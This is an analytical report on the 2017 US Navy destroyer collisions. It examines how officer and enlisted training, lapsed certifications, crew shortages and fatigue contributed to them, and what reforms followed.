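In 2003 the Navy closed the 16-week course and sent new officers straight to their ships with its entire curriculum on disks, an arrangement known as "SWOS in a Box" after the school's initials. The Balisle report, a Navy study of the surface fleet that predated the collisions, concluded that shorter officer training, smaller crews and other savings had helped cause a decline in readiness.

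By 2017 the Navy had restored most of the lost weeks of schooling, so the newest officers on the two destroyers had probably been better taught than those who joined a decade earlier. The cuts may have done more harm among more senior officers. Those who joined between 2003 and 2012 would often have been department heads, or close to it, by 2017, and so responsible for much of the training aboard ship. The Review recommended extra lessons in automatic radar plotting, electronic charts and the Automatic Identification System (AIS) for officers who had qualified without the classroom course.

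But the shorter courses cannot fully explain the collisions. Destroyer captains usually have more than 15 years of service, so most of those in command in 2017 would have attended the 16-week school. The McCain's captain still split the controls a few hundred yards from a tanker.

### Learning the radar from the previous watch

An operations specialist (OS) began with an apprentice course, which the Review found too weak on how radar works. The Navy had no further course for mid-level petty officers or for the most experienced. Specialists learned to plot, tune a radar and track ships mostly from colleagues.

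The Navy also gave specialists no formal training in using Aegis consoles to track nearby ships. Those who stood watch as surface warfare coordinator (SUWC) learned both the console and the job at sea. On the Fitzgerald, an officer, Lieutenant Woodley, stood that watch. He may not have taken a course for the position either, since the Review recommended establishing formal training for it.

On-the-job training can work well when the teacher is good, and most sailors learn to handle lines and anchors that way. But a trainee may not notice poor radar training, because a radar set to the wrong pulse length still shows a picture, and an operator who has never seen a better one has no reason to doubt it. On the Fitzgerald, the belief that automatic tracking caused trouble had spread until people left it off, and a newcomer would have learned to do the same. Fort wrote of "a culture of complacency,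 of accepting problems", according to Navy Times (2019).

Quartermasters, the enlisted sailors who plot the ship's position on the bridge, had somewhat better schooling. Their first course became compulsory in 2015, and the Navy had since added a second and opened its five-week navigators' course to senior quartermasters. The navigators' course revealed large gaps in their earlier training. About 45 percent of the quartermasters who started it did not finish, and basic chart plotting was one of the main reasons. In this course, they also took the same rules of the road examination as officers for the first time.

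Since 2015, the Fitzgerald had been without a chief quartermaster, who would normally train the other quartermasters. Navy Times reports that the ship's squadron and Navy officials in the United States knew about the vacancy.

### Qualified on the day they arrived

Three people on the McCain's bridge were on loan from the cruiser Antietam: the junior officer of the deck, the boatswain's mate of the watch and the lee helmsman. The Antietam was under repair, and the loan gave them time at sea to work toward qualifications. The McCain's watchbill listed them as already qualified. The junior officer of the deck and the boatswain's mate were qualified the day they reported aboard, and neither did anything to requalify. The lee helmsman qualified within a few weeks.

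The cruiser's steering controls differed significantly from the McCain's, yet the boatswain's mate and the lee helmsman handled the transfer of the throttles.

Lending sailors is sensible because it fills gaps in one crew and lets people from a ship in the shipyard keep up their skills. But neither the squadrons nor the command responsible for surface ships had a policy on how borrowed sailors should qualify on a Yokosuka ship with different equipment.

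Requalifying might not have helped these three much. The U.S. Navy's collision report found that the people responsible for training the McCain's bridge watchstanders did not know the steering system well enough to run a rigorous program. The most senior officer responsible for the training standards lacked a general understanding of how to transfer steering between consoles. Many of the McCain's own sailors misunderstood the red button, so a borrowed sailor who asked about it might well have got the wrong answer.

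The offices that supplied the new console share some of the blame. Three months before the installation began, the McCain received extensive guidance that was unclear about what would happen to existing qualifications. An accompanying assessment of training needs left out the enlisted sailors who would stand watch at the helm.

The submarine force handled the same problem much more clearly. Instructions for one submarine about to receive new equipment stated that installing it "invalidates the following watchstander qualifications" and listed them, starting with officer of the deck. They also gave a phased plan for requalifying and named who would monitor it.

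If the McCain had followed this rule, its helmsmen and bridge officers would have lost their qualifications when the ship received the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System (IBNS). Someone would have had to learn the system properly to requalify them. That is a strong argument for the rule, though following it takes a lot of time, and ships in Japan had little to spare.

It is harder to say how much the rule contributes to the submarine force's record, because submariners also seem to maintain higher standards in other ways. Over two years, inspectors found an average of six faults in a submarine's navigation equipment when they arrived, compared with 35 for cruisers, destroyers and minesweepers. The Navy's experts attributed the difference partly to the fact that submarine technicians both operate and maintain their equipment.

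### What the navigation tests left out

A crew earns certification one mission area at a time. In each area, assessors from the Afloat Training Group check that the equipment works, review the basics, coach the crew through exercises and then grade a final event. For navigation, the squadron commander's staff also ride along beforehand to check that the ship is safe to take to sea.

All four ships in the 2017 accidents had passed both the ride and the final event. By itself, this is weak evidence against the tests, because a crew needs the certification for unrestricted operations and almost any ship that has an accident at sea will have passed at some point. The contents of the tests are stronger evidence against them.

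The squadron's ride covered only navigation in restricted waters and in poor visibility, and did not require anyone to watch a bridge team working without the captain and executive officer. On the Fitzgerald, both had gone below more than two hours before the collision. Its checklist used yes-or-no answers and set no standard for skill with radar, AIS or electronic charts. Assessors did not have to know the systems on the ship they were assessing. For two of the four ships, the squadron had nobody qualified to conduct the ride, so the Afloat Training Group did it.

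The final certification did not test whether the crew could track other ships and stay clear of them. Only the exercises simulating poor visibility tested how well the bridge and the CIC worked together to deal with nearby ships. A bridge team could therefore get a satisfactory grade even if it and the CIC had failed to cooperate, or if its officers could not use radar properly in open water.

Simulators ashore might have filled some of these gaps, but they had no CIC, and the required courses trained officers without the enlisted sailors who stood watch with them. The simulators also could not reproduce the steering and throttle controls, which differed from ship to ship. Crews therefore had no rigorous way to practice for a real or apparent loss of steering, which the McCain's crew faced in the Singapore Strait.

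The Navy made matters worse by holding the squadron's ride on the first day of sea trials and the final certification at the end of the same trip, to get Yokosuka destroyers back into service quickly. Three of the four ships had recently come out of major maintenance and gone through a shortened version of the process.

In the Fitzgerald's February 2017 assessment, four months before its collision, an assessor noted by hand for most of the individual events that the bridge had trouble communicating with other stations. The summary did not mention this pattern. The assessors also noted that the crew had problems taking timely and accurate fixes of the ship's position and had not reviewed the captain's standing orders and night orders. They recorded such shortcomings as corrected on the spot or to be covered in later training.

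The individual sheets showed that communication was a weakness, but a squadron commander who read only the summary could not have seen this. The comments do not establish that the assessors had noticed that the bridge and the CIC were not talking to each other, since "other stations" could mean several places.

Inspectors may have written such reports partly out of kindness. Members of various inspection teams told the reviewers they wanted to avoid "putting Sailors on report" before giving them a chance to improve. They tended to share their frankest criticism with the enlisted specialists they were helping, while the captain had to search long technical reports to find it.

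### Expired certifications

Certification in surface warfare might have exposed some of these weaknesses. Assessors did not grade cooperation between the bridge and the CIC for this certification either, but a crew could hardly complete the more advanced exercises without it. The certification had lapsed on all four ships, by nine to 17 months.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, found that 37 percent of the warfare certifications held by cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June 2017, up from 7 percent in January 2015. *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton 2017), the GAO's testimony to the Senate, reported that more than two-thirds of the expired certifications had been out of date for five months or more. The Comprehensive Review similarly reported that completed certifications in the Japan-based force fell from 93 percent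 in 2014 to 62 percent in 2016.

The GAO later gave Congress figures for each ship's certifications as of 26 June 2017. On the Fitzgerald, 15 of 22 had expired, including seamanship, which was ten months out of date. On the McCain, seven of 22 had expired, two of them more than two years earlier. Of the ten mission areas the GAO concentrated on, certifications had expired in all ten on the Fitzgerald and in six on the McCain, according to WTKR's *Navy ships in deadly collisions had lengthy training lapses* (2017).

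A Navy official objected, partly rightly, that the GAO was counting advanced certifications for fighting, and that the Pacific destroyers and cruisers did better on the basic ones for operating a ship. Several of the lapsed areas, such as cruise missiles, were unrelated to avoiding collisions, and both the Fitzgerald and the McCain were current in navigation. But eight of the 11 cruisers and destroyers based in Japan had let their certification in seamanship, a basic skill, expire.

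Even a current seamanship certification would have been weak evidence of a crew's skill. To earn one, a crew had to recover a person from the water and moor to a buoy, among other tasks. The Antietam held a current certification when it ran aground while anchoring. An expired certification also does not prove that a crew has lost a skill.

The main reason for the lapses was the schedule. The Navy planned for cruisers and destroyers based in the United States to spend 26 percent of their time on dedicated training, and for those based in Japan to spend none. Pendleton reported that crews in Japan instead trained while under way or between trips, which officials called "train on the margins". In 2015 the Defense Department agreed to fix the timetables and reported that it had new ones, but these were still under review two years later. Defense Daily's *GAO Finds 37 Percent Japan-Based Destroyer/Cruiser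 Warfare Certifications Expired* reports that Pendleton also blamed the Navy's decision to double the number of ships based overseas since 2006.

The Fitzgerald came out of eight months in dry dock in early 2017 with a crew that was up to 70 percent new, by Lieutenant Commander Furqan's estimate. It was supposed to go out for a few weeks of training and an exercise off Guam, but the Seventh Fleet kept giving it new missions, and it did not come home for four months. Navy Times' *A watery hell* (2019) reports that those missions displaced training and certifications, and that 36 sailors, nearly all of those assigned to the compartment that later flooded, were overdue for refresher training on how to escape from it.

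A captain whose ship had an expired certification was supposed to write a plan for managing the risk. Nearly every ship in Japan had such a plan. In most of them, the captain gave lack of time as the cause and proposed to reschedule the training, which did nothing about the risk in the meantime. Federal News Network reported that Admiral William Moran, the Navy's second-ranking officer, said requests for waivers were increasing "at an alarming rate". He said changed schedules, late maintenance and extra missions made it hard to get assessors aboard before a certification ran out.

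The average cruiser or destroyer in the Seventh Fleet was under way for 162 days in 2016, up from 116 in 2015. Headquarters and the ships tended to believe that this much time at sea kept crews sharp. That belief is reasonable up to a point, because people have to go to sea to learn to drive a ship. But a watch team that passes other ships too close, night after night, without calling the captain also learns to expect no consequences.

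### Fort's test of the rules

Three weeks after the Fitzgerald's collision, Rear Admiral Fort's investigators gave the ship's officers a surprise test on the rules of the road. The 22 who took it averaged 59 percent. Three scored above 80 percent and seven below 50. Four officers refused to take the test, including Coppock, who had been the officer of the deck during the collision, and the executive officer, Commander Babbitt.

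Babbitt told Navy Times that he declined because he was under investigation and Fort had read him his rights. He also thought the test was unfair because the officers had spent the weeks since the accident going from one event to another, including a memorial service, and nobody had been thinking about "how many lights a 50 meter towing vessel on inland waterways should have."

He was probably right that grief and exhaustion lowered the scores. But Fort gave the same test to officers of another destroyer for comparison, and they did about as badly. Unless that ship had problems of its own, the collision cannot explain most of the result. The lack of warning is a weak excuse too, because an OOD has to know the rules without reviewing them first.

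Babbitt's remark about towing lights is a reasonable objection, because an average score does not show which rules the officers had forgotten, and some rules matter far more than others. The relevant rule on 17 June required the Fitzgerald to give way to a ship on its starboard side. According to the U.S. Navy's collision report, Coppock at first intended to do nothing because she mistook the Crystal for a ship that would pass farther off, which suggests a tracking mistake more than ignorance of that rule. The scores are good evidence that the Navy was qualifying officers who did not know the rules well, but weaker evidence that ignorance of the rules caused this collision.

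### How merchant officers did

The Navy's critics often compare its officers unfavorably with merchant officers, who must meet international standards and demonstrate their skills before they advance. The reviewers visited the Maritime Institute of Technology and Advanced Studies, a U.S. school that tests merchant officers in scenarios lasting a day or two. The school assesses how they handle the ship, communicate, use their equipment, manage a bridge team and apply the rules.

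The institute had carried out more than 1,600 of these assessments. In 35 percent, the officer could not tune the radar properly. In 36 percent, the officer turned to port when a collision was imminent, as Coppock did. Thirty percent did not properly use the safety features on electronic charts. The officers generally relied too much on those charts and neglected the radar and the view from the window.

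These figures make the Fitzgerald's radar team look less exceptional. They also suggest that licenses and documented sea time, which the Navy lacked, do not guarantee skill. Adopting the merchant system would probably have improved the Navy's training, but some watchstanders would still have qualified without the skills they needed.

The comparison is limited because the Review does not explain how the institute's candidates were chosen for testing. If employers tended to send people they had doubts about, the failure rates would be too high for merchant officers as a whole. There were also no matching figures for naval officers, so nobody could say in 2017 which group was better. The Navy had never tested its officers this way over the course of their careers, and the Review recommended that it start, with a check before anyone first qualified as officer of the deck.

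## Crew size, working hours and fatigue

In 2017, the Navy's ships in Japan were short of the people and time needed for training. Part of the shortage went back to the early 2000s, when the Navy decided that automation would let it run ships with fewer sailors. It later reversed that decision, but it gave ships no clear instructions for using the larger crews and could not fill all the restored positions. Sailors worked longer and slept less than the Navy planned. It is harder to say how much their fatigue contributed to the collisions, because most of the Navy's evidence for it is indirect.

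### Optimal manning

In the 2000s the U.S. Navy tried to cut the yearly cost of its destroyers by running them with fewer sailors, a policy called optimal manning. According to its Comprehensive Review, the Navy changed long-standing watch practices between 2001 and 2004 to make do with smaller crews. To help the smaller watch teams cope, it bought commercial navigation tools like those on merchant ships and added them to existing bridges piece by piece.

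Two to four people can run a merchant ship's bridge. With that in mind, the Navy sought approval from 2003 to 2005 to spend destroyer construction money on developing a bridge for three. The steering controls would move forward so that the junior officer of the deck could both keep a lookout and steer the ship while the officer of the deck (OOD) supervised. Consoles beside them would show radar, electronic charts and the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and the OOD would need only "minimal support" from the combat information center (CIC).

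That last assumption is directly relevant to the collisions because the plan gave up much of the CIC's independent check in return for a better display on the bridge. This could be a fair trade if the display works, but the display arrived late and incomplete. The first two destroyers received the integrated equipment in 2011, and the Navy at first kept AIS out of it because of the risk of cyberattack. In 2017 the Fitzgerald's bridge radar console still could not show AIS data. On the McCain, data from the same type of radar overloaded the electronic charts in heavy traffic, so watchstanders switched off the connection.

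The comparison with merchant ships also has limits. A warship needs people to fight and to control fires and flooding after an attack, so the number needed to steer it is a poor guide to the crew size it needs.

### The Balisle panel and the return to larger crews

The Navy could also reduce the number of sailors a ship was calculated to need, without reducing the work, by assuming that each sailor would work longer hours. Planners calculate crew size from the ship's workload and the hours they expect each sailor to work, which they take from the Navy Standard Work Week. For example, a hypothetical ship with 21,000 hours of work a week would need 350 sailors working 60 hours each, but only 300 working 70.

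In 2010 the Balisle panel, named after the retired vice admiral who led it, blamed both methods and the cuts to officer training for part of the surface fleet's decline in readiness. The panel also found that ships were perpetually short 8.4 percent of their people, and recommended compensating by raising the crews of optimally manned ships to 110 percent of their authorized size. With the same 8.4 percent shortage, those ships would then have about 101 percent of their original authorized crew.

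The panel noticed a mismatch between how often ships asked for more resources and the working day it observed on board, and it suggested changing the daily routine to get more maintenance done. It warned that its remedies would take "more effort and more time on the part of our crews". The panel was mainly worried about the condition of the ships, and someone worried about sleep might have interpreted the same working day differently.

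The Navy's 2012 budget plan restored about 2,200 positions, including 1,313 for destroyers, or roughly 20 for each destroyer then in service. In 2013 the Navy's leaders returned to the earlier manning practices. But they did not give ships clear guidance on how to change their watches after nine years with smaller teams, or tell the engineers modernizing the bridges that the plan had changed.

The Comprehensive Review reports that the Navy's navigation manual listed watch positions but did not prescribe when to fill them. Captains generally copied the watch teams they had inherited or known on earlier ships, and most of those in command in 2017 would have spent part of their careers on ships with reduced crews. Nobody the reviewers interviewed could name a source that explained how to use the installed equipment together. The documents and training that came with the McCain's new steering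 and navigation system were still based on optimal manning.

Fourteen people were on the McCain's bridge when it collided, although the Navy had developed the ship's integrated controls for a team of three. The extra people did not help much, because none of them worked out what had happened to the steering and throttles. The reviewers recommended that the Navy define which watches a ship must fill, on the bridge and in the CIC, in every operating condition. It is hard to connect the lack of such guidance to a particular mistake on the Fitzgerald, whose CIC had people in all the main positions for tracking ships. The guidance might have made more difference on the Fitzgerald's bridge, where nobody was looking out to starboard.

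### The shortages of 2017

Positions restored in the budget can still go unfilled. The Navy had 1,546 empty positions at sea in March 2016 and 6,592 a year later. It had recruited an unusually large group in 2013, and as those sailors finished their sea tours they moved to jobs ashore. The Navy expected the shortage to keep growing into 2018 and to start easing only sometime in 2019.

The Navy measures crews by "fill," the share of a ship's positions that have someone in them, and "fit," the share that have someone with the right rank and skills. A ship can do well on fill and still lack a person it badly needs. The Fitzgerald, for example, had been without a chief quartermaster since 2015, but in a crew of about 300 that vacancy lowered fill by only a third of a percentage point.

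Shortages across the fleet were concentrated in particular jobs, where some classes of ship lacked 15 to 20 percent of the sailors they needed. On surface ships, the share of positions requiring the most critical enlisted skills that were filled by suitable sailors rose from 72 percent in 2012 to 81 percent in September 2017, but almost one in five still lacked a suitable sailor.

Ships in Japan covered crew shortages by borrowing sailors from other ships. After 1 May 2017, 49 sailors in scarce jobs, including operations specialists, went temporarily from ships under repair to ships that were about to deploy. Many of the receiving ships would not otherwise have met the requirements to leave. However, the borrowed sailors lost time for school and rest, and those left behind had more work.

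The reviewers concluded that, apart from manpower, direct funding for ships in Japan had not contributed to the accidents. GAO, Congress's auditor, went further in 2024, stating that crew shortages contributed to the fatal collisions. The most direct example is the missing starboard lookout on the Fitzgerald, if ProPublica is right that a shortage of people was part of the reason. The less direct link between crew shortages and the collisions is through working hours and sleep.

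### How a shortage becomes lost sleep

Someone has to be at a watch station around the clock, however many sailors are available. If three sailors share the station, each stands watch eight hours a day, and if one leaves, the other two each stand 12. Losing one sailor from a larger group has a smaller effect, but a 15 percent shortage still adds about 18 percent to everyone else's watch hours, and a 20 percent shortage adds 25 percent.

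The Navy's plan already assumed a 13-hour working day at sea. When the Navy analyzed its standard work week, it found that sailors' actual time differed from the plan as follows.

| Use of time | Difference from the plan |
|---|---|
| Assemblies, inspections and sick call | 64% more |
| Training and drills | 58% more |
| Watchstanding | 29% more |
| Sleep | 28% less |
| Eating | 37% less |
| Personal and Sunday time | 51% less |

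The percentages are not directly comparable because they apply to different numbers of hours. Assemblies and inspections take up a small part of the week, so a 64 percent overrun on them may take less time than 29 percent extra on watch. If the plan gives a sailor eight hours of watch and eight hours of sleep a day, he stands about two hours and 20 minutes more watch than planned and sleeps about five and three-quarters hours, two and a quarter fewer than planned. In this example, the extra watchstanding alone would account for the lost sleep.

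The extra hours spent on watch are close to what a 20 percent crew shortage would produce, but that doesn't prove a shortage was the cause, because a sailor who is aboard but not yet qualified leaves the same gap in the watch rotation as a missing one. A larger crew wouldn't shorten drills or inspections that everyone attends. More sailors would therefore have helped with watches and maintenance, but the rest of the extra work depended on how much the Navy and each captain demanded.

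The staffing plan itself may also have called for too few sailors. In October 2017 the Navy was studying how much work destroyer crews do in port. It had finished reviewing one of its seven staffing documents for the class, and the initial results indicated that destroyers needed more enlisted sailors to meet even the minimum readiness standard.

### The Fitzgerald crew's day

According to the timeline in the U.S. Navy's collision report, the Fitzgerald's whole crew had to be back aboard by 0600 on 16 June 2017. The navigation briefing was at 0900. The crew set the sea and anchor detail at 1030, left the pier at 1130, and anchored 40 minutes later to load ammunition. They set the detail again at 1545, and the ship was moving by 1624.

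The crew practiced helicopter landings from 1736 to 2111. At 1747 they also had to set a smaller navigation team because the ship was near shoal water, and they kept it in place until 1835. They set that team again at 2116, when the ship approached land so that small boats could take a group of trainers ashore. The boat work ended at about 2300, when the 2200 to 0200 watch section had already been on duty for at least an hour.

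A sailor who reported at 0600 and didn't nap had been awake for at least 16 hours when that watch began and 19 and a half when the ships collided. Anyone who had slept at home had probably been up longer. The timeline doesn't show who took part in each event, and some sailors in the section may have had a quiet hour in the afternoon. But most of the events needed extra people at their stations, and the crew set a special navigation team four times in 11 hours.

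Rear Admiral Fort thought the watchstanders were "at least as fatigued" as Benson, the captain, who had gone to bed. The public report blames the ship's leaders for letting the schedule tire out the crew and for not assessing the risk. They could have reduced at least some of that risk by excusing the late watch section from part of the afternoon's work, or by keeping a senior officer rested for the passage out to sea, though they could not have done much about a schedule that put ammunition, flying and trainers into a single day.

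### Watches matched to the body clock

People sleep best when they sleep at the same time every day, because the body clock runs on a cycle of about 24 hours. A fixed watch rotation allows regular sleep by giving each sailor the same watches every day. The Comprehensive Review recommends three such patterns, which repeat every 12 or 24 hours: three hours on watch and nine off, four on and eight off, or six on and 18 off.

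A rotation of five hours on and ten off repeats every 15 hours, so a sailor who starts a watch at 2200 starts the next at 1300, then at 0400, 1900 and 1000. The hours when he can sleep keep changing, and his body never gets used to them.

A good watch rotation doesn't guarantee enough sleep. A sailor who stands watch from 2200 to 0200 and again from 1000 to 1400 has eight hours between watches. If he needs half an hour to get to bed and another hour to wash, eat and take over the next watch, he can sleep for six and a half hours at most. The Review is therefore optimistic in suggesting that this pattern allows eight hours of unbroken sleep. If the ship holds a meeting at 0730 and a drill at 0830, he may get only five. The reviewers made the same point about 12 hours on and 12 off, which follows the body clock perfectly but doesn't allow for the paperwork sailors have to do after watch. To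 make a fixed rotation work, the captain has to move meals, meetings and drills out of the hours when sailors sleep.

The cruiser Lake Champlain had a fixed watch rotation when it hit a fishing boat in May 2017, but its daily routine did not fit the rotation, so watchstanders had to relieve one another for meals at awkward times. Just before the collision, two junior operations specialists took over from four more senior ones who were going to eat. The McCain had no fixed rotation, and there too a meal changed the team at a bad moment, putting the inexperienced Bordeaux at the helm.

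Fatigue is a particular problem when a ship leaves port, because sailors who have been sleeping at night ashore need several days to adjust to any new pattern. Watchstanders on the cruiser Antietam, which ran aground on the day it left its berth, reported "fair" to "poor" sleep during this adjustment. The Fitzgerald collided on its first night out, so a lighter workload that day would have helped its crew more than a fixed watch rotation, which would have had little effect so soon.

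### How much fatigue explains

The reviewers classed fatigue as a contributing factor in both fatal collisions, meaning that correcting it might have prevented them. An appendix to the Review marks it as present in all four 2017 accidents. The NTSB listed the Navy's poor oversight of fatigue as a factor in the Fitzgerald collision but not in the McCain collision. The Navy's public reports have a section of findings on fatigue only for the Fitzgerald.

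The Navy's evidence is weaker than the agreement between these inquiries suggests. For the Fitzgerald, the reviewers inferred fatigue from the day's schedule. For the McCain, they relied on witnesses who described fatigue and even exhaustion, but as a morale problem. Neither source measures how long watchstanders had slept or how well they were performing. For the Antietam, by contrast, the reviewers compared the sleep that watchstanders reported with existing data on the performance of tired Navy crews.

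They also cited research in which people's performance fell by as much as 30 percent after one night without sleep, and by up to 60 percent during the second night if they had to do continuous mental work. Those conditions were more extreme than those of the Fitzgerald's watch, whose members were at the end of a very long day but had not necessarily missed a night's sleep.

Another way to test the explanation is to ask which mistakes a rested crew with the same training would still have made. The answers below are judgments based on what the inquiries found about each mistake.

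| Mistake | Would a rested crew have made it? |
|---|---|
| Fitzgerald: leaving the radar on the wrong pulse length | Almost certainly, since it had probably been wrong all year |
| Fitzgerald: posting lookouts only to port | Probably, since this was a matter of numbers and assignments |
| Fitzgerald: not calling the captain | Probably, since watchstanders had often failed to call him before |
| Fitzgerald: confusing one merchant ship with another | Possibly, but a more alert officer might have checked |
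| Fitzgerald: canceling the right turn, and the conning officer freezing | Possibly, since the crew had not practiced emergencies |
| McCain: overlooking the small text that showed which station was steering | Possibly, since the display was poor and the helmsman new |
| McCain: leaving the throttles unlinked | Probably, since the lee helmsman came from a ship with different controls |
| McCain: misunderstanding the red button | Almost certainly, since much of the crew had learned it wrong |

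Tests of officers from outside the two ships support these answers. Officers of another destroyer also did badly on Fort's test of the rules of the road, which more sleep would not have taught them. Many of the merchant officers assessed ashore turned to port in an emergency or could not tune a radar, though they were presumably better rested than a destroyer's crew at 0130.

Fatigue is a better explanation for lapses of attention. Tired people react more slowly, check less and stick with their first idea of a situation. This fits the Fitzgerald's OOD, who kept believing that the Crystal would pass at 1,500 yards. It may also fit the McCain's bridge team, who spent more than two minutes looking for a mechanical failure. But a rested person who doesn't know the equipment can behave the same way, and the Navy's evidence doesn't distinguish fatigue from lack of knowledge.

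Exhaustion was also too common to explain by itself why these particular ships collided. In surveys, crews on 21 of the 22 ships based in Japan repeatedly reported exhaustion, high stress and lack of sleep, yet most of those ships did not hit anything that year. Fatigue could still have raised the risk for all of them, which would help explain why one fleet had so many accidents, but not which ships had them.

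The need for rest also affected who was on the bridge. Sanchez, the McCain's captain, delayed the sea and anchor detail partly to let his crew sleep. This was a reasonable response to their tiredness, but it left the bridge without the people most likely to notice the mistake. Their absence may have mattered more than any effect of tiredness on the judgment of those on watch.

Calling fatigue a "contributing" cause is about right, but poor training explains more of the individual mistakes. The two are difficult to separate completely because the same shortage of people and crowded schedule caused both. A crew that is 20 percent short in an important job has less time to sleep and to practice. Giving the Fitzgerald's watch section the afternoon off might have made the officer of the deck more alert, but it would not have taught the combat information center team to tune its radar.

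### Crews and sleep since 2017

The Navy issued a fatigue policy in 2017, after the collisions, but applied it inconsistently. Auditors surveyed officers in 2020 and estimated that 14 percent slept seven hours or more a day on their latest deployment, while 67 percent slept five or less, according to GAO's *Additional Efforts Are Needed to Manage Fatigue* (2021). Most of the officers saw workload and crew shortages as barriers to proper rest. They also reported "cultural resistance" to the new practices, according to Navy Times' *Navy masking extent of manning shortfalls in the surface fleet* (2021).

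The Navy tightened the policy in December 2020 to direct ships to follow the guidelines, and in September 2022 it required them to collect data on fatigue. When the Navy reported to Congress in March 2023, the average sailor in the surface force was still getting only 5.25 hours of sleep. The standard was at least 7.5 hours available for sleep, according to GAO's *Challenges to Addressing Sailor Fatigue in the Surface Fleet Continue* (2023), though a sailor may be awake for some of that time. The Navy told Congress that it had mostly met its three goals for managing fatigue, but the goals cannot have been very demanding if sailors averaged so little sleep.

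Surface ship crews have grown, but so has the shortage of sailors. The command responsible for surface ships said in 2023 that the ships had an average of 14 more sailors than in the summer of 2017, according to Military Times' *Watchdog surface fleet sailors still not getting enough sleep* (2023). Auditors found that the average shortage rose from 8 percent of required enlisted crew in October 2016 to 15 percent in September 2020. Both can be true if the Navy's estimate of the crew it needs rose faster than actual crew sizes, as the first results of the destroyer study suggested it would.

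The Navy also understated its crew shortages. Until February 2021, it measured them against the number of positions it had funded, which was smaller than the number required according to its workload studies. For example, a ship with 300 required positions, 280 funded positions and 266 sailors would be 5 percent short of its funded number but 11 percent short of its required number.

More recent counts cover different parts of the fleet.

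| Date | What was counted | Shortage |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Empty positions at sea | 6,592 |
| Late 2023 | Enlisted sailors on carriers, surface ships and attack submarines | Nearly 14,000 |
| Spring 2025 | Positions at sea | 20,000 to 23,000 |
| December 2025 | Positions at sea | 20,683 |

The 2023 figure comes from a GAO report, summarized in GAO (2024) and covered in Navy Times' *How a sailor shortage is crippling ship maintenance at sea* (2024). The auditors also found that newer sailors might not be fully prepared for maintenance work and wanted more hands-on training. In 2025 Vice Admiral Richard Cheeseman, then the Navy's personnel chief, told the Senate there were 20,000 unfilled positions at sea. Admiral James Kilby put the shortage at about 23,000 in May, according to the naval magazine Seapower (2025). The December count and a sea-duty fill rate of 88.2 percent appear in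 Navy Matters (2026), a blog hostile to the Navy's leadership, but the count is the Navy's own.

The shortage had probably not shrunk, but the early and late figures may use different methods, so they don't establish that it tripled. ClearanceJobs, a trade site, reports that Cheeseman expected up to 2,000 fewer gaps by the end of September 2025 and another 8,000 fewer a year later. Whether the Navy met the first target depends on whether the starting point is his 20,000 or Kilby's 23,000. If it met the second, it would still have had more than 12,000 empty positions at sea in the fall of 2026.

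Cheeseman's larger goal was to fill every enlisted job to 100 percent by the end of 2026. Even that would not necessarily give every ship a full crew. The 2017 Comprehensive Review explained that the Navy could have enough people in a job overall and still have empty positions at sea, because injuries, legal problems and failed screenings kept about 15 percent of sailors from filling them.

The Navy signed up 45,000 recruits by early July 2026, three months ahead of schedule (Ceder, 2026, *Navy hits 45,000 recruits three months ahead of schedule*). This should help fill the surface force's most junior positions. Seapower's *Status of the Surface Force* reported that 8,179 of these were empty after the 2024 recruiting year and warned that gaps among chief petty officers will take more years to fill. Recruits need many years of service to become chiefs, so a ship with the Fitzgerald's vacancy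 for a chief in 2026 could not fill it with any of that year's recruits.

Longer deployments have added to the strain, recently averaging closer to a year than to the Navy's goal of seven months (Nieberg and Roza, 2026, *Acting Navy Secretary says longer deployments are 'because' there aren't enough ships*). Hung Cao, the acting secretary, told senators in November that the Navy had 286 ships and needed 355. With fewer ships for the same missions, each crew spends more time at sea, which was also the problem in the western Pacific in 2017.

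The Navy has carried out four of the eight recommendations that GAO made in 2021, most of them about how it counts crews and collects data. The recommendation to address the causes of fatigue remains open. In a 2022 survey, sailors' two leading reasons for poor sleep were workload and uncomfortable mattresses. Two trials of devices that track sailors' sleep, begun in 2020, showed promise but lacked money to expand. As of January 2026, the Navy had put one office in charge of fatigue and expected to decide by September 2027 how to fund and introduce a system for managing it. It expected to finish developing better mattresses a year after that.

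## Retraining watch teams after 2017, and what later tests and incidents showed

After the collisions, the Navy focused its reforms mainly on teaching junior officers to drive ships and testing them more often. It carried out most of what it planned, but there is little public evidence that the reforms improved watch teams. They also did much more for the bridge than for the combat information center (CIC).

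### What the Navy changed

The Comprehensive Review and the Strategic Readiness Review led to 111 recommendations. By January 2018 the Navy had carried out 11 from the Comprehensive Review, according to U.S. Pacific Fleet's *Surface Force commander directing the future of the Surface Fleet* (2018). A new course for junior officers of the deck and tests for qualified ones were still under consideration.

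The largest change was in schooling. Before the collisions, new officers received 174 hours of ship-driving instruction, split between a course before their first ship and another before their second. In November 2019, Pendleton, of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported that the Navy had added 29 hours to those courses. A new four-week course had brought the total to 361 hours in June 2019, and the Navy planned to reach 535 by 2021. In a pilot of the new course, newly commissioned officers studied the recent collisions and then practiced increasingly difficult situations in simulators, according to the U.S. Navy. The Navy expected to spend about $467 million through fiscal year 2025, including on two simulator centers in San Diego and Norfolk.

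Goulette (2026) reports in *A new era of maritime excellence*, a Navy article, that hours in bridge simulators rose from about 300 to more than 800. He must be counting something different from the GAO, whose 174 hours included only 56 in simulators. Both counts show roughly a threefold increase.

The table lists the main reforms, drawn from Pendleton's record of what the Navy did about the GAO's recommendations and from the dated list in the U.S. Navy's *Surface Force Readiness Reforms* (2019).

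| Reform | What it was meant to repair | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|
| Longer officer courses | New officers arrived unable to do their first bridge job | New four-week course in June 2019, later six weeks; another of three weeks between an officer's first two ships |
| Ten skill checks over a career | The Navy did not test officers regularly | All ten in place by March 2022 |
| Logbooks of watches and maneuvers | Nobody knew how much practice an officer had had | Required from September 2018; data on more than 1,400 officers analyzed by February 2024 |
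| Standard criteria for qualifying as officer of the deck (OOD) | Each captain applied a personal standard | Sent to captains between December 2019 and February 2021 |
| Rules on recent practice | Skills fade between watches | Extra steps to stay qualified after 45 days without a watch, and more after 90 |
| A command to oversee the readiness of ships in Japan | Ships sailed with expired certifications | Established by April 2018 |

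The reforms for the CIC are harder to trace. *Navy Overhauls Ship Navigation Training After Deadly Collisions* (2019) reports that by November 2019 the first school for operations specialists had modern equipment, including a laboratory for the electronic chart system. The Navy also added material on radar navigation to the basic course for new officers, according to Pendleton. But it is unclear whether the Navy set up the formal training that the Comprehensive Review recommended for surface warfare coordinators (SUWCs). The GAO's audit covered ship driving, so it does not settle the question.

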